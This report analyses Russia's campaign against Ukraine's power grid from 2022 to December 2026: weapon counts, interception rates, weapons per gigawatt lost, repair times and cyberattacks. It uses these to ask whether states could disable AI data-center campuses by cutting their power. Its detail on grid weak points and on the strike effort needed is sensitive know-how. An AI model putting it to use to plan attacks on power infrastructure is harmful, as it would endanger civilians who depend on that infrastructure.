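# Lessons of Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid for disabling data centers

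## The power grid, the campaign and the question about AI data centers

If a state wanted to stop an AI project that broke an agreement or threatened its security, could it cut the electricity instead of destroying the buildings and chips? Large AI projects run on AI campuses, which are sites with one or more data centers that train or run AI models. A campus draws from about a hundred megawatts to several gigawatts. If the supply is cut, its computers stop unless batteries, generators or an on-site power plant take over. An attacker might prefer to cut the power because that could spare the people in the buildings and leave the chips intact. Whether this would work also matters for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rival states deter one another from a dangerous lead in AI by threatening to sabotage AI projects, because the threat would be a weak deterrent if the sabotage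 would fail.

The main evidence comes from Ukraine, where Russia has attacked substations, transformers and power plants with missiles and drones since October 2022 and was still doing so in December 2026. Olga Khakova and three co-authors, writing in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point, call Ukraine a "world laboratory for energy warfare". The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid* (2024), a study for the US Congress, treats the case as unique because Ukraine has had to run a damaged grid for years while a capable enemy kept damaging it. Russia has also changed its targets several times, so the campaign has tested more than one theory of how to break a power system. The comparison with an AI campus is loose, because Russia wants to wear down a whole country rather than switch off one customer that may have its own generators. Ukraine is therefore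 good evidence on how a grid fails and how fast engineers can repair it, but weaker evidence on what happens at the site of a data center.

### How power reaches a user

Generators at a power plant produce electricity at a fairly low voltage, and a transformer next to the plant raises the voltage to reduce losses along the line. The power a line carries is roughly its voltage times its current, while the energy it loses as heat grows with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a line needs a tenth of the current to carry the same power, so it loses about a hundredth as much energy. The transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries power from plants to regions, and in Ukraine it runs mainly at 220 to 750 kilovolts. Closer to the users, more transformers lower the voltage, and the distribution grid carries the power to homes, shops and most businesses. Very large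 industrial users often connect directly to the transmission grid.

The lines meet at substations, where transformers change the voltage and switches let operators isolate a damaged section. *Як Росія намагається зруйнувати енергосистему України* (Holovinskyi, Harasym and Lytvynov, 2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, explains that when a strike damages a substation, engineers move its users onto other lines if they can. If those lines cannot take the whole load, some homes lose power, even if every power plant in the country is running normally.

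The hardest part of a substation to replace is the large power transformer, a custom-built machine that changes voltage at high power. Ukraine's transmission substations commonly use autotransformers, which can weigh more than 200 tons. *Russian power supply strikes seek to sap Ukraine’s will*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), explains Russia's early interest in these machines. Ukraine's centralized grid depended on them to move power from plants to users. Western parts did not easily fit the Soviet-era design, few factories made replacements, and delivery took a long time.

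A grid must also match supply to demand at every moment, because its wires store almost no energy. All the generators on one network turn in step, at 50 cycles per second in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the energy of their rotation covers the difference for a few seconds, but they slow down and the frequency drops. If it falls too far, plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which deepens the shortage and can bring down the rest of the network. To prevent this, operators deliberately disconnect some users, which is called load shedding. Many of the outages in Ukraine are scheduled load shedding, in which the operator turns off one district so that hospitals, water pumps and the grid itself keep working.

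The other relevant rule is N-1, under which engineers plan the transmission grid so that it can lose any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generating unit, and still serve everyone without overloading what remains. Planning for one loss at a time makes sense in peacetime, when large failures are mostly unrelated and two rarely happen in the same hour, but much less sense under a missile salvo, when an attacker can choose several elements and hit them together. *Energy System Resilience*, the International Energy Agency's study of the lessons from Ukraine, defines resilience as the ability to cope with events that exceed standard planning conditions, and a salvo is such an event.

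A single hit on a healthy grid should achieve little, because engineers designed it to withstand one. Khakova and her co-authors describe transmission networks as "inherently redundant" and report that Ukrainian engineers routed power around destroyed nodes and stripped damaged equipment for spare parts. But each detour uses up some of that redundancy, leaving fewer ways to route power around the next loss.

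### Ukraine's grid before the invasion

Before the invasion, Ukraine had much more generating capacity than it needed. The Congressional Research Service gives 59 gigawatts of installed capacity in 2021. Much of it was too old or too poorly maintained to run, but 37.6 gigawatts were available at the start of 2022, and generation that year peaked at 21.3 gigawatts, on January 27. The invasion then closed factories and drove millions of people from their homes, and daily demand fell by roughly 40%.

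Ukraine's power plants could generate much more electricity than the country needed when the campaign began, which helps explain why Russia could destroy or capture so many of them before Ukraine ran short of generating capacity. In October 2022 an adviser to the Ukrainian government said that the plants could still make enough electricity, but the grid could no longer carry it to consumers. A country with less spare capacity would run short sooner if it suffered the same losses.

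The network was in worse shape than one would expect from the capacity figures. The transmission lines could not carry the full output of some nuclear plants. The economy used about twice as much energy per unit of output as the world average. Years of price controls and unpaid bills had left little money for investment.

Nuclear plants supplied, and still supply, the minimum power that the country always needs. Ukraine has four. Russian forces have held the largest, at Zaporizhzhia, since 2022, and its reactors are shut down. The other three have a capacity of 7.7 gigawatts, which is half of Ukraine's remaining capacity, according to the IEA. Nuclear plants run around the clock because their output cannot rise or fall quickly, as Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, points out. Thermal and hydroelectric plants therefore have to adjust to changes in demand. *Holding the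 Grid* (2026), a study by the Ukrainian energy think tank DiXi Group, argues that these flexible plants are the most valuable targets in the system, because they are scarce and hard to restore, and the grid cannot stay in balance without them.

Until February 2022 Ukraine's grid was also synchronized with Russia's, as it had been in Soviet times. A larger synchronized network is more stable because a sudden loss in one place is small compared with the whole, but Ukraine depended for that stability on the country that was about to invade it. The invasion began during a planned test in which Ukraine disconnected from Russia and ran its grid alone, and some observers think Russia timed it that way. Ukraine never reconnected to Russia's grid. In March 2022 it synchronized with the grid of continental Europe, which gave it the stability of a far larger network and later a source of imported power.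 Khakova and her co-authors credit this link, together with repair crews and Western aid, for Ukraine's survival, and they warn that a more isolated grid such as Taiwan's would have no such help. However, cross-border lines can carry only so much power, and what arrives in the west still has to reach the cities farther east.

### The campaign from 2022 to December 2026

Russia has used three main classes of weapon:

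- One-way attack drones are small unmanned aircraft that carry a warhead and destroy themselves on the target; Popova (2026), in *The winter war*, describes both the ordinary Shahed type, which flies at up to 250 kilometers per hour, and a newer jet-powered version that is harder to intercept.
- Cruise missiles fly through the air under engine power for the whole trip and can steer on the way.
- Ballistic missiles climb on a rocket and fall at very high speed, which leaves defenders little time and only a few kinds of interceptor that can stop them.

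DiXi Group divides the campaign up to February 2026 into six phases. The last two rows of the table, which are based on later reports, continue the sequence.

| Period | Main targets | Events |
|---|---|---|
| February–September 2022 | Fuel: refineries, oil depots, pipelines | Capture or shutdown of large thermal plants near the front |
| October 2022–March 2023 | Grid: substations and other transmission nodes | Near-total loss of supply on November 23, 2022 |
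| April 2023–February 2024 | Various, with mixed types of missile and drone | Fewer massive waves; destruction of the Kakhovka dam |
| March–December 2024 | Thermal and hydroelectric power plants | About 10 gigawatts destroyed or damaged |
| January–September 2025 | Gas production, storage and pipelines | Temporary loss of up to 40–50% of daily gas output |
| October 2025–February 2026 | Gas, grid, power plants and city heating together | Outages as the normal way of running the system |
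| March–August 2026 | Various | Strikes at a lower rate, without a real pause |
| September–December 2026 | Substations, including smaller ones; lines; power plants | Record monthly strike counts |

The phases show where Russia concentrated its attacks, and they overlap. DiXi Group places the second half of 2024 in the power-plant phase, but the Kennan Institute, a Washington research center, notes that Russia again struck transmission sites in those months, including some that bring in electricity from Europe. The labels fit the first winter best. Using data from the nonprofit ACAPS, the Congressional Research Service counted 585 attacks on electricity infrastructure in the year after the invasion, of which 566 were on the supply network and only 19 on power plants, including nuclear ones.

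In the simpler, two-stage account by Khakova and her co-authors, Russia first tried to disrupt the grid, found that engineers kept working around the damage, and in the spring of 2024 switched to destroying the power plants themselves, which take years to rebuild. The capacity figures fit this account well. According to the IEA, Ukraine lost 19 gigawatts in the first year of war to occupation, destruction and damage, and the attacks of spring 2024 brought capacity down to 12 gigawatts. Ukraine then restored 3 gigawatts before the winter and avoided major blackouts that season.

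In the winter of 2025–2026 Russia attacked substations, power plants, gas and heating at the same time, which is harder to reconcile with a clean move away from the grid. On January 15, 2026, consumption was around 18 gigawatts and the system could supply about 11, according to President Zelenskyy's figures, which DiXi Group cites. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia massively shells energy sector over 60 times in 4 years* (2026) reported that, four years into the war, DiXi Group had counted at least 64 massive attacks on energy infrastructure and estimated that Russia had occupied, damaged or destroyed about two-thirds of the pre-war generating capacity.

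In the autumn of 2026, Russia again made substations a main target. The overnight attack of September 30 was the largest since the previous heating season, according to 24 Kanal's *Россия начала новую волну ударов по энергетике Украины еще до зимы* (2026), and the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, read it as the start of a new systematic campaign. Holovinskyi and colleagues counted 76 strikes on energy sites in August, 93 in September and 227 in October, and among the sites that Russia hit repeatedly, substations stood out. They give two reasons for the change. Jet-powered drones cost less than missiles, so smaller sites that were not worth a missile have become worth attacking. Ukraine was also running out of interceptors for ballistic missiles. It also seems plausible, though they do not say so, that after four years of damage the grid had fewer alternative routes for power,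 so a strike on a substation did more harm than the same strike would have done in 2022.

Ukraine's energy ministry counted far more strikes, over 1,000 since September, as ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) reported on November 21. Holovinskyi and colleagues counted 320 in September and October, and three more weeks at October's pace would not account for the difference. They used published reports, which will miss some attacks, and the ministry may also define a strike more broadly. The steep rise in October is more reliable than either total.

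The campaign continued into winter. Ukrinform's *Лише за три дні зими РФ завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці* (2026) gives an official figure of more than 40 strikes in the first three days of December, about the same daily rate as the ministry's autumn total implies. Bern (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*, describes intensifying attacks on Kyiv and other cities, with three daytime strikes in a row. According to Vivdych (2026), in *Fix it, get hit again*, the grid operator extended round-the-clock outages to most regions for December 4, and the energy minister accused Russia of targeting repair crews. By then, a UN commission of inquiry had found that the energy attacks amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity (United Nations in Ukraine, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure*,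 2026).

### Cyberattacks on the same grid

A state that wanted to turn off an AI campus quietly might prefer hacking to missiles. Russia has tried both on Ukraine's grid, and it has been hacking for longer. In December 2015 attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian military intelligence broke into the computers of regional distribution companies and opened circuit breakers by remote control. About 225,000 customers lost power for a few hours. A year later the same group tried again with software that could send the commands automatically, which in principle made the attack easier to repeat at scale. Programming errors spoiled much of the attack and no major outage followed, but operators had to close breakers by hand at the affected substations without a full view of their system. In April 2022 a third attempt reached nine substations of a regional utility before Ukrainian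 defenders detected and stopped it.

The Congressional Research Service compared cyberattacks and physical attacks on the grid and judged the physical ones "much more destructive", both in cost and in lost service. Workers can drive to a substation and close a breaker that a hacker has opened, but they have to find a replacement for a transformer that a missile has burned out.

The Congressional Research Service attributes the poor results of the cyberattacks partly to the attackers' mistakes and some luck, and partly to Ukrainian crews who knew how to run the grid by hand and had been fighting off the same opponent since 2014. This weakens the comparison, because a more careful attacker might do better against a utility without that practice. Even so, Russia had years of access, strong motives and a war to win, and the outages its hackers caused lasted hours. To delay an AI project for months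 by the same means, a state would have to permanently damage equipment or keep getting back in, and Russia's hackers managed neither in the attacks the Congressional Research Service reviewed.

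## How many missiles and drones were used, and what they disabled

By late February 2026, Russia had launched about 15,600 missiles and drones in mass attacks on Ukraine's energy system, according to DiXi Group. To judge how hard the grid is to disable, we also need to know how many arrived (were neither intercepted nor lost on the way) and how many hit their intended targets. Ukraine publishes launches and interceptions for most attacks, and the difference is roughly the number of arrivals. Hits are much harder to count. Ukraine restricts reporting on damage because details would help Russia plan its next strike, and only Russia knows what each weapon was supposed to hit.

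### What the totals include

Most published totals cover weapons launched at all targets in Ukraine, not only the power grid. A list in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) adds up to about 9,250 drones and missiles. About 1,900 were reconnaissance drones or Lancets, small attack drones that Russia uses mostly near the front. Another 4,455 are in a single category that combines Shahed-type attack drones with decoys. Readers cannot work out from such a list how many weapons with a serious warhead were heading for a power plant or substation.

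Counts of attacks differ even more. DiXi Group counts 64 massive attacks on energy in the first four years of the invasion. In January 2026, Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, gave a total of 612 attacks, according to *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIII* by the data analyst Marcus Welsch. Power Magazine's *Europe’s Grid Is Already a Hybrid War Target*, which summarizes a study by the European power industry group Eurelectric, gives 1,065 attacks to the end of 2024 and 1,225 more in 2025, or about 2,290 in all. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. DiXi counts a night with several hundred weapons as one attack, and only if the energy ministry or Ukrenergo, which runs the transmission grid, called it massive. It leaves out the smaller strikes that happen almost every day near the front.

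Power Magazine cites an estimate that by September 2023 more than 6,500 missiles and 3,500 drones had destroyed about half of Ukraine's energy infrastructure. But DiXi Group counts only about 1,900 weapons in mass attacks on energy up to September 2024, a year later. Most of the 10,000 weapons in the first estimate must have been aimed at other targets or used in small local strikes. Dividing the damage by all 10,000 would make the grid seem about five times harder to damage than dividing it by DiXi's count.

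DiXi's count is the best long series available, but it is too high for energy on the nights it covers, and it omits the energy strikes on all other nights. It takes the number of weapons from Air Force reports, which appear to cover everything Russia launched on a given night, including weapons that were never meant for the energy system. For example, the attack of November 3, 2026, was aimed mainly at energy, but it also hit a hospital in Kharkiv, and 29 people died in a settlement in the Zaporizhzhia region, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says Russia attacked energy infrastructure overnight with roughly 300 drones* (2026).

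Independent trackers report similar numbers of drones but different numbers of missiles. For October 2025, Kyiv Dialogue, the German-Ukrainian group that publishes Welsch's monitor, counted 5,298 drones, 162 cruise missiles and 108 ballistic missiles. *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives about 5,300 drones, 74 cruise missiles and 148 ballistic missiles. Even close agreement would be limited evidence that the figures are accurate, because trackers tend to start from the same daily reports by the Ukrainian Air Force. *Russian strikes on Ukrainian energy CI*, from the defense consultancy Rochan Consulting, also relies on those reports. It warns that they have become more obscure and advises readers to look at trends and ignore the exact figures.

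The problem got worse in the autumn of 2026. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) lists at least 159 missiles launched in November but at least 194 shot down, so its launch figure must be far too low. Reports from two nights alone add up to more than 186 launches, with 76 on November 3 (Shmyhal, cited in Culverwell, 2026, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*) and more than 110 on November 20 (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026, *Russia hit energy lines that support nuclear plants*). One likely reason for the undercount is that the Air Force did not disclose that autumn how many ballistic missiles Russia had launched.

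### How the attacks grew

DiXi counts about 2,800 missiles and drones in mass attacks on energy from 2022 to 2024, and about 12,800 from the start of 2025 to February 2026. According to its earlier report, Russia launched more than 1,400 missiles and about 500 drones in the 25 attacks between September 2022 and September 2024. Subtracting these from the four-year totals leaves about 1,500 missiles and 12,200 drones in 39 later attacks. The average attack grew from about 76 weapons, three-quarters of them missiles, to about 350, nine in ten of them drones. Missiles per attack fell from about 56 to 38.

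Rochan Consulting saw the same shift across all targets. As of November 2025, drones had made up about 96% of launches after June, and Russia had stopped firing salvos of 90 to 120 missiles. The large salvos had resumed by the time of the attack on November 20, 2026.

These figures are small beside the total for all targets. Reuters' *Russian drones swarm smaller Ukrainian power stations, data shows* cites a defense ministry count of over 1,000 missiles and 27,000 Shahed-type drones launched by Russia from November 2025 to March 2026. That is more than twice DiXi's later total, which covers about fourteen months of mass attacks on energy. The periods only partly overlap, so one total can't be subtracted from the other. But even if Russia had launched every weapon in DiXi's total during those five months, more than half of its launches in that period would still fall outside it.

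Russia used around 7,500 long-range drones in May 2026, the most in any month until then, and 4,861 in July, according to Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*. But it launched 376 missiles in July, the most in any month since 2022. Jet-powered drones also replaced some of the older type. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) estimates that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. In November, Owl Insight counted 6,421 drones, about 44% of them jet-powered.

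### How interception changes the ratio

If Ukraine's interception rate falls from 90% to 80%, twice as many drones arrive, the same effect as doubling the number launched. In July 2026, Russia launched 15% fewer drones than in June, but the interception rate fell from 90.1% to 86.8%. By these figures, about 640 drones arrived in July, compared with about 570 in June.

The interception rate for ballistic missiles is much lower and has fallen much further. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions out of an estimated 331 launches of ballistic and hypersonic missiles over 83 days that autumn. It attributes the low rate to a shortage of American Patriot interceptors after the Pentagon delayed deliveries. The 8% is less certain than the older figures in the table because the number of launches is a research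 group's estimate.

| Period | Drones intercepted | Cruise missiles intercepted | Ballistic missiles intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022–September 2024, mass attacks on energy | About 90% | About 75% | Few | DiXi Group |
| January 2026, all targets | 83% | 62% | 40% | Welsch |
| July 2026, all targets | 87% | 68% | 28% | Welsch |
| September–November 2026, all targets | 82% (November only) | No figure | 8% (including hypersonic) | Owl Insight, The New Voice of Ukraine |

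A much larger share of missiles than drones gets through, so the mix of weapons matters as well as the number. In January 2026 missiles made up 3% of the weapons Russia launched and almost 9% of those that arrived. Missiles also tend to carry more explosive. Welsch calculated that drones made up 93% of launches in July but carried 28% of the explosive that got past Ukrainian defenses.

Three large attacks show that the number of missiles and drones launched is of little use for judging what they disabled. The figures for August 2024 combine DiXi's data with Bukvy's *Ukraine’s air defenses down 102 missiles and 99 on Monday*, and those for November 2025 come from the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

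| Attack | All weapons launched | All weapons that arrived | Missiles launched | Missiles that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, largest of the month | 236 | 35 | 127 | 25 |
| November 8, 2025 | 503 | 88 | 45 | 36 |
| November 3, 2026 | 365 | At most about 65 | 76 | 24 |

Russia launched 45 missiles in November 2025, 32 of them ballistic. That was about a third as many missiles as in the August 2024 attack, but more of them arrived. A year later, only 17 of the 76 missiles were ballistic, and Ukraine stopped about two-thirds of the salvo.

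In March and April 2026, Russia hit roughly four targets for every five drones that Ukraine did not intercept. The air-war monitor of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, lists 671 such drones and 515 targets hit for March, and 722 drones and 595 targets hit for April. The remaining drones presumably missed, crashed or were decoys. The figures cover targets of every kind, and a hit does not always disable anything, since some of the large transformers now stand inside shelters.

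### The first winter and the turn to power plants

The mass attacks of the first winter were small by later standards, but they nearly brought down the whole grid. The strike of November 15, 2022, left around 10 million consumers in Kyiv and 17 regions without power, according to DiXi. The grid failed almost completely on November 23, though operators soon restored it. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the average household spent a total of five weeks without electricity between October 10 and the end of December.

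Strikes caused only part of Ukraine's large loss of generating capacity over the same period. A UN assessment cited by the Congressional Research Service found that available capacity fell by 51% between early 2022 and April 2023. That would leave about 18 of the 37.6 gigawatts available before the invasion. Another assessment found that Russia held about 10 gigawatts of Ukraine's installed capacity in 2023. Occupation may well account for around half of the loss, though this estimate is rough because installed and available capacity are different measures. A distant attacker that only fires missiles could not count on capturing capacity this way.

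In 2024 Russia turned to power plants. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that UN human rights monitors recorded nine waves of attacks on energy facilities between March 22 and August 31, in 20 of the 24 government-controlled regions. The monitors estimated the loss at roughly 9 gigawatts, about half of what Ukraine needs in winter. By June, 73% of the country's thermal generating units were out of operation, and some cities had blackouts of 12 hours or more a day in summer, when demand is usually easier to meet.

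Eurelectric says Russia made the change because Ukraine had shown it could reconnect a grid that had been broken into pieces. This is plausible and fits the simpler two-stage account of the campaign, but it leaves out that Ukraine's pre-war surplus of capacity was mostly gone by early 2024. If the attacks removed 9 gigawatts and left about 12, the IEA's figure, then Ukraine had about 21 before them and needed about 18 in winter. Russia's earlier gains on the ground had made power plants a much better target, because nearly every further gigawatt destroyed would now cause a shortage.

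The shift in targets was also less distinct than a division into phases suggests. DiXi describes the first campaign as aimed at thermal and hydroelectric plants as well as substations, and it began in September 2022 with strikes on both in the Kharkiv region. The Congressional Research Service found that the overwhelming majority of early strikes targeted transmission. Both accounts can be right if Russia used many weapons on each of a few plants and struck many substations often. Transmission would then account for a larger share of the first winter's strikes than of the weapons used.

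Since autumn 2024, Russia has directed a large part of its effort at gas production and other targets that neither produce nor carry electricity. DiXi's energy totals include the weapons used on gas, but these affected electricity indirectly, through the supply of fuel for heating and for gas-fired plants.

### The spread to smaller substations

The best evidence on smaller substations comes from the Centre for Information Resilience, a London research group that shared its data with Reuters. It mapped 270 strikes on Ukraine's energy system using videos whose locations it could confirm. Small substations accounted for 58% of the strikes it verified between October 2025 and April 2026, up from 31% in the same months a year earlier. The total number of verified strikes also rose sharply, so if the sample is representative, strikes on small substations more than doubled.

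The Centre's sample may not be representative. It can only map strikes that someone filmed and its researchers could locate, and the 270 it mapped are a small fraction of the attacks in other counts. Small substations in towns may also be easier to film than large ones outside them. The rise from one winter to the next is more reliable than either percentage, unless filming habits changed a lot in between.

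Joshua Scriven, an investigator at the Centre, attributes the change to the supply of drones. Before 2025, Russia had to save them up for a large attack. Once it could launch over a hundred on an average day, it had enough to strike less important targets too. Ukraine also has far too many small sites to defend them all. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs the Energy Research Centre in Kyiv, says it has 115 to 120 high-voltage substations and more than 3,000 smaller transformers. The military analyst Konrad Muzyka, whom Welsch cites, sees a further purpose: strikes near the border forced Ukraine to move repair crews and air defenses away from more important sites in the interior. This would make the strikes worthwhile for Russia even where they did little direct damage.

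Strikes on distribution substations do mostly local direct damage. Scriven says they will not have a large-scale effect on the wider grid, although tens of thousands of people may lose power. These strikes are therefore a limited guide to attacks on AI campuses, because a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts would probably connect to the transmission grid and might not be affected at all by the loss of small substations around it.

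### The damage in autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Russia struck small and large sites together. After the October 13 attack, President Zelenskyy said that 26 energy sites were significantly damaged and at least 600,000 people had no power. The November 3 attack stopped generation at three thermal power plants owned by DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company. *Russia strikes 6 major power substations, causing outages across Ukraine* (Shakhova, 2026) reports that a week later Russia hit six major substations in four regions in one night.

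The November 20 attack damaged the grid so badly that nuclear plants had to reduce their output, and parts of Kyiv and ten regions lost power, according to *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine* (Culverwell, 2026). DiXi counts at least seven attacks between July 2025 and February 2026 in which nuclear units reduced output or shut down, although no weapon directly damaged a nuclear site. A strike on transmission can therefore reduce generation for hours or days without damaging a power plant, and figures for destroyed capacity don't include this loss.

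Shmyhal said on October 30 that Russia had carried out more than 350 attacks on energy facilities since September and damaged more than 800 pieces of equipment at substations and power plants (Shakhova, 2026, *Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September*). ForUA's *Російські атаки пошкодили понад 800 одиниць обладнання на енергооб’єктах* (2026) adds that about 350 of those pieces were a total loss. An average attack therefore damaged a little over two pieces of equipment, about one of them beyond repair.

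Shmyhal's figure of 350 attacks is also close to the 320 strikes that Texty's journalists counted for September and October. The ministry therefore probably counted something else in its later figure of over 1,000 strikes, perhaps individual weapons or damaged objects.

The World Bank estimates about $25 billion of damage to the energy sector and over $90 billion for its rebuilding and recovery, according to Reuters. Welsch cites $64–70 billion for damage as of January 2026. The estimates presumably cover different things. For example, one may count only repairs while another also includes lost income and modernization.

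### Weapons per location and per gigawatt

Power Magazine reports that Russia's attack of November 8, 2025, hit 25 locations and cut power in five regions. Russia launched 503 weapons, or about 20 for each location, but only 88 arrived, or between three and four for each location. Assuming that all 503 hit something would overstate the number that reached each location almost sixfold. A plan based on four launches per location would only make sense against a country without air defenses. These averages treat every weapon as aimed at one of the 25 locations, and they don't show how badly each one was damaged. A location might be a power plant that stopped for months or a substation that lost one piece of equipment.

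The 2024 attacks give the best estimate of how many weapons it took to disable generating capacity, because Russia was mainly attacking power plants and a loss figure exists for the same months. DiXi recorded nine massive attacks that year up to September. At its two-year average of 76 weapons per attack, Russia would have used about 700. That is probably too low, since attacks were growing. If the largest used 236 and the other eight matched the spring maximum of 150, the total would be about 1,400. Ukraine lost 9 gigawatts, so Russia launched roughly 75 to 160 weapons per gigawatt lost. About a quarter of the weapons in DiXi's two-year count arrived, and at that rate 20 to 40 would have arrived per gigawatt lost. Some of the weapons were fired at substations and gas storage, so the number for power plants alone was lower.

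The same calculation for the following period gives a much higher number of weapons per gigawatt. According to the IEA, the attacks of spring 2024 left Ukraine with 12 gigawatts and engineers then restored 3, so the country entered the winter of 2024–2025 with about 15. In mid-January 2026 the system could supply about 11. In between, Russia launched around 13,000 weapons in mass attacks on energy. With a net loss of 4 gigawatts, that is more than 3,000 weapons per gigawatt, at least twenty times the 2024 figure. Measured from the low point of 12 gigawatts, the net loss is only 1 gigawatt, so the ratio is about 13,000 weapons per gigawatt, at least eighty times the 2024 figure.

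The twentyfold or eightyfold change in this ratio overstates any decline in the effectiveness of Russian weapons. Drones had replaced most of the missiles, and many weapons were aimed at gas and heating facilities. Engineers repaired plants during those months, so the net loss of capacity is much smaller than the damage. The two capacity figures also measure slightly different things, because damaged lines and imports affect how much power a system can supply. Although these months look the least efficient for Russia by this ratio, they were the worst of the war for Ukrainian consumers, and each lost gigawatt mattered more than before. On February 12, 2026, Ukraine expected peak demand of 16.4 gigawatts and had 12.3 from its own plants and imports, so every additional loss meant more hours without power for someone.

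An outage on January 31, 2026, shows the limits of any such ratio. According to Welsch, no attack that night caused it. Two lines failed, one of them a link to Moldova and Romania, and the failure spread through a grid already badly damaged. Nuclear plants had to reduce output, and Kyiv's metro stopped with passengers in the tunnels. The count of weapons behind this outage could be zero, or it could include those Russia had fired at the grid since 2022. On a healthy grid with spare lines and plants, the first few hundred weapons would disable less than the average suggests, while the same number would disable much more after years of damage.

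Russia's choices also affected these numbers. Rochan Consulting notes that Russia slowed its strikes in 2022 even though the grid was close to failure. Russia has repeatedly stopped short of causing a complete collapse, perhaps because it still hopes to control Ukraine and would not want to inherit a country without electricity. If so, the four-year totals reflect how many weapons Russia chose to use, and an attacker in a hurry might get a quicker result from a similar number.

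## How quickly supply came back, and when repair fell behind

A state that wants to stop an AI project for months needs to know how long the damage from a strike on the project's power supply will last. In Ukraine, engineers switched users onto undamaged lines within hours where those lines could take the load. Repairing or replacing substation equipment took days if the parts were in stock and could take months if they weren't. Rebuilding a power plant took months or years.

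A repair time runs from the disabling strike until supply returns, even by a temporary route. A substation can therefore have a repair time of a few hours and still be wrecked half a year later, because its users now get power from elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service attributes Ukraine's ability to restore power in the first winter largely to such operational measures rather than to comprehensive repair.

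### Repair times by type of damage

The fastest way to restore supply is to switch consumers to backup routes. In November 2025, Russian strikes cut off about 332,000 consumers in the Chernihiv region. Switching to backup routes halved that number within a few hours, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2025). The other half presumably had no backup route with spare capacity and had to wait for repairs.

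The method works less well as damage accumulates. According to DiXi Group, many small losses break a network into pieces, overload the remaining routes and force operators to switch more often. Supply then stays irregular for some time after the power plants restart.

Ukrenergo, Ukraine's grid operator, said its crews had cut the time to install a large power transformer from two or three months in peacetime to three or four days, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is the company's own claim, and it covers only installation, assuming a suitable transformer is already in Ukraine. DiXi Group similarly says that mobile substations, which arrive as ready-made units that crews only have to connect, reduce recovery from weeks to days.

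Local repairs still took days in the fifth winter of the war. In November 2026, Russia damaged ten facilities of the energy company DTEK around Kyiv in one week, cutting power to more than 203,000 families, and repairs took four days (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*).

Near the front, repair depends more on whether crews can reach the damage than on equipment. The occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had no outside power for a month in the autumn of 2025, its tenth such blackout since the invasion, and relied on diesel generators for safety. The blackout ended when workers finished repairing one high-voltage line, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. DiXi Group calls Russia's tactics in frontline regions "scorched earth." Constant shelling there leaves crews only short periods to work safely, so a repair that takes days in central Ukraine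 can take weeks, even if the parts are in stock.

Power plants are the slowest to recover. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025), a study for an Estonian think tank, cites DTEK's count of 41 times its staff brought thermal plants back from zero after shelling between February 2022 and August 2024. Some of those plants were in ruins again after being repaired. The count shows that many damaged plants can run again, but not how long each repair took, and it may treat a restart after light damage the same as a long rebuild.

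DiXi Group's capacity figures give a better idea of the pace. In May 2024, after Russia's spring attacks, Ukraine had 2.5 gigawatts of thermal capacity available, including plants that also heat cities. It had 3.6 gigawatts in November and 4.7 in May 2025. The net gain over the year was 2.2 gigawatts, compared with the 17.1 gigawatts of such capacity Ukraine had before the invasion. Russia struck again during that year, so crews must have repaired more than that.

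| Damage | How supply or capacity returned | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional network, Chernihiv, November 2025 | Switching to backup routes | A few hours for half of 332,000 consumers | Ukraine's Ministry of Energy |
| Local network around Kyiv, November 2026 | Repair under continuing strikes | Four days | Mukhina |
| Large power transformer | Installing a replacement already at hand | Three to four days (two to three months in peacetime) | Congressional Research Service |
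| Substation | Connecting a mobile substation | Days instead of weeks | DiXi Group |
| High-voltage lines near the front, autumn 2025 | Repair of one line | About a month | Ukraine's Ministry of Energy |
| Thermal power plants, from May 2024 | Repair and rebuilding | A year for a net 2.2 of the 14.6 gigawatts lost since 2022 | DiXi Group |

Capacity has also come back faster than this. Ukraine's available generating capacity fell to 13.6 gigawatts at the end of 2022 and recovered to 18.3 by April 2023, a gain of 4.7 gigawatts in about four months, according to UN figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. Russia had mostly aimed at substations that winter, so the damage to plants was probably lighter, and its attacks were becoming less frequent by then.

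### The blackout of November 23, 2022

The worst single power failure of the war is also the best example of fast recovery. On November 23, 2022, Russia struck energy sites and homes in Kyiv and in regions from Lviv in the west to Donetsk in the east, the Ukrainian news site Babel reported. The attack was probably not much larger than the average attack in the first two years, which used about 76 weapons.

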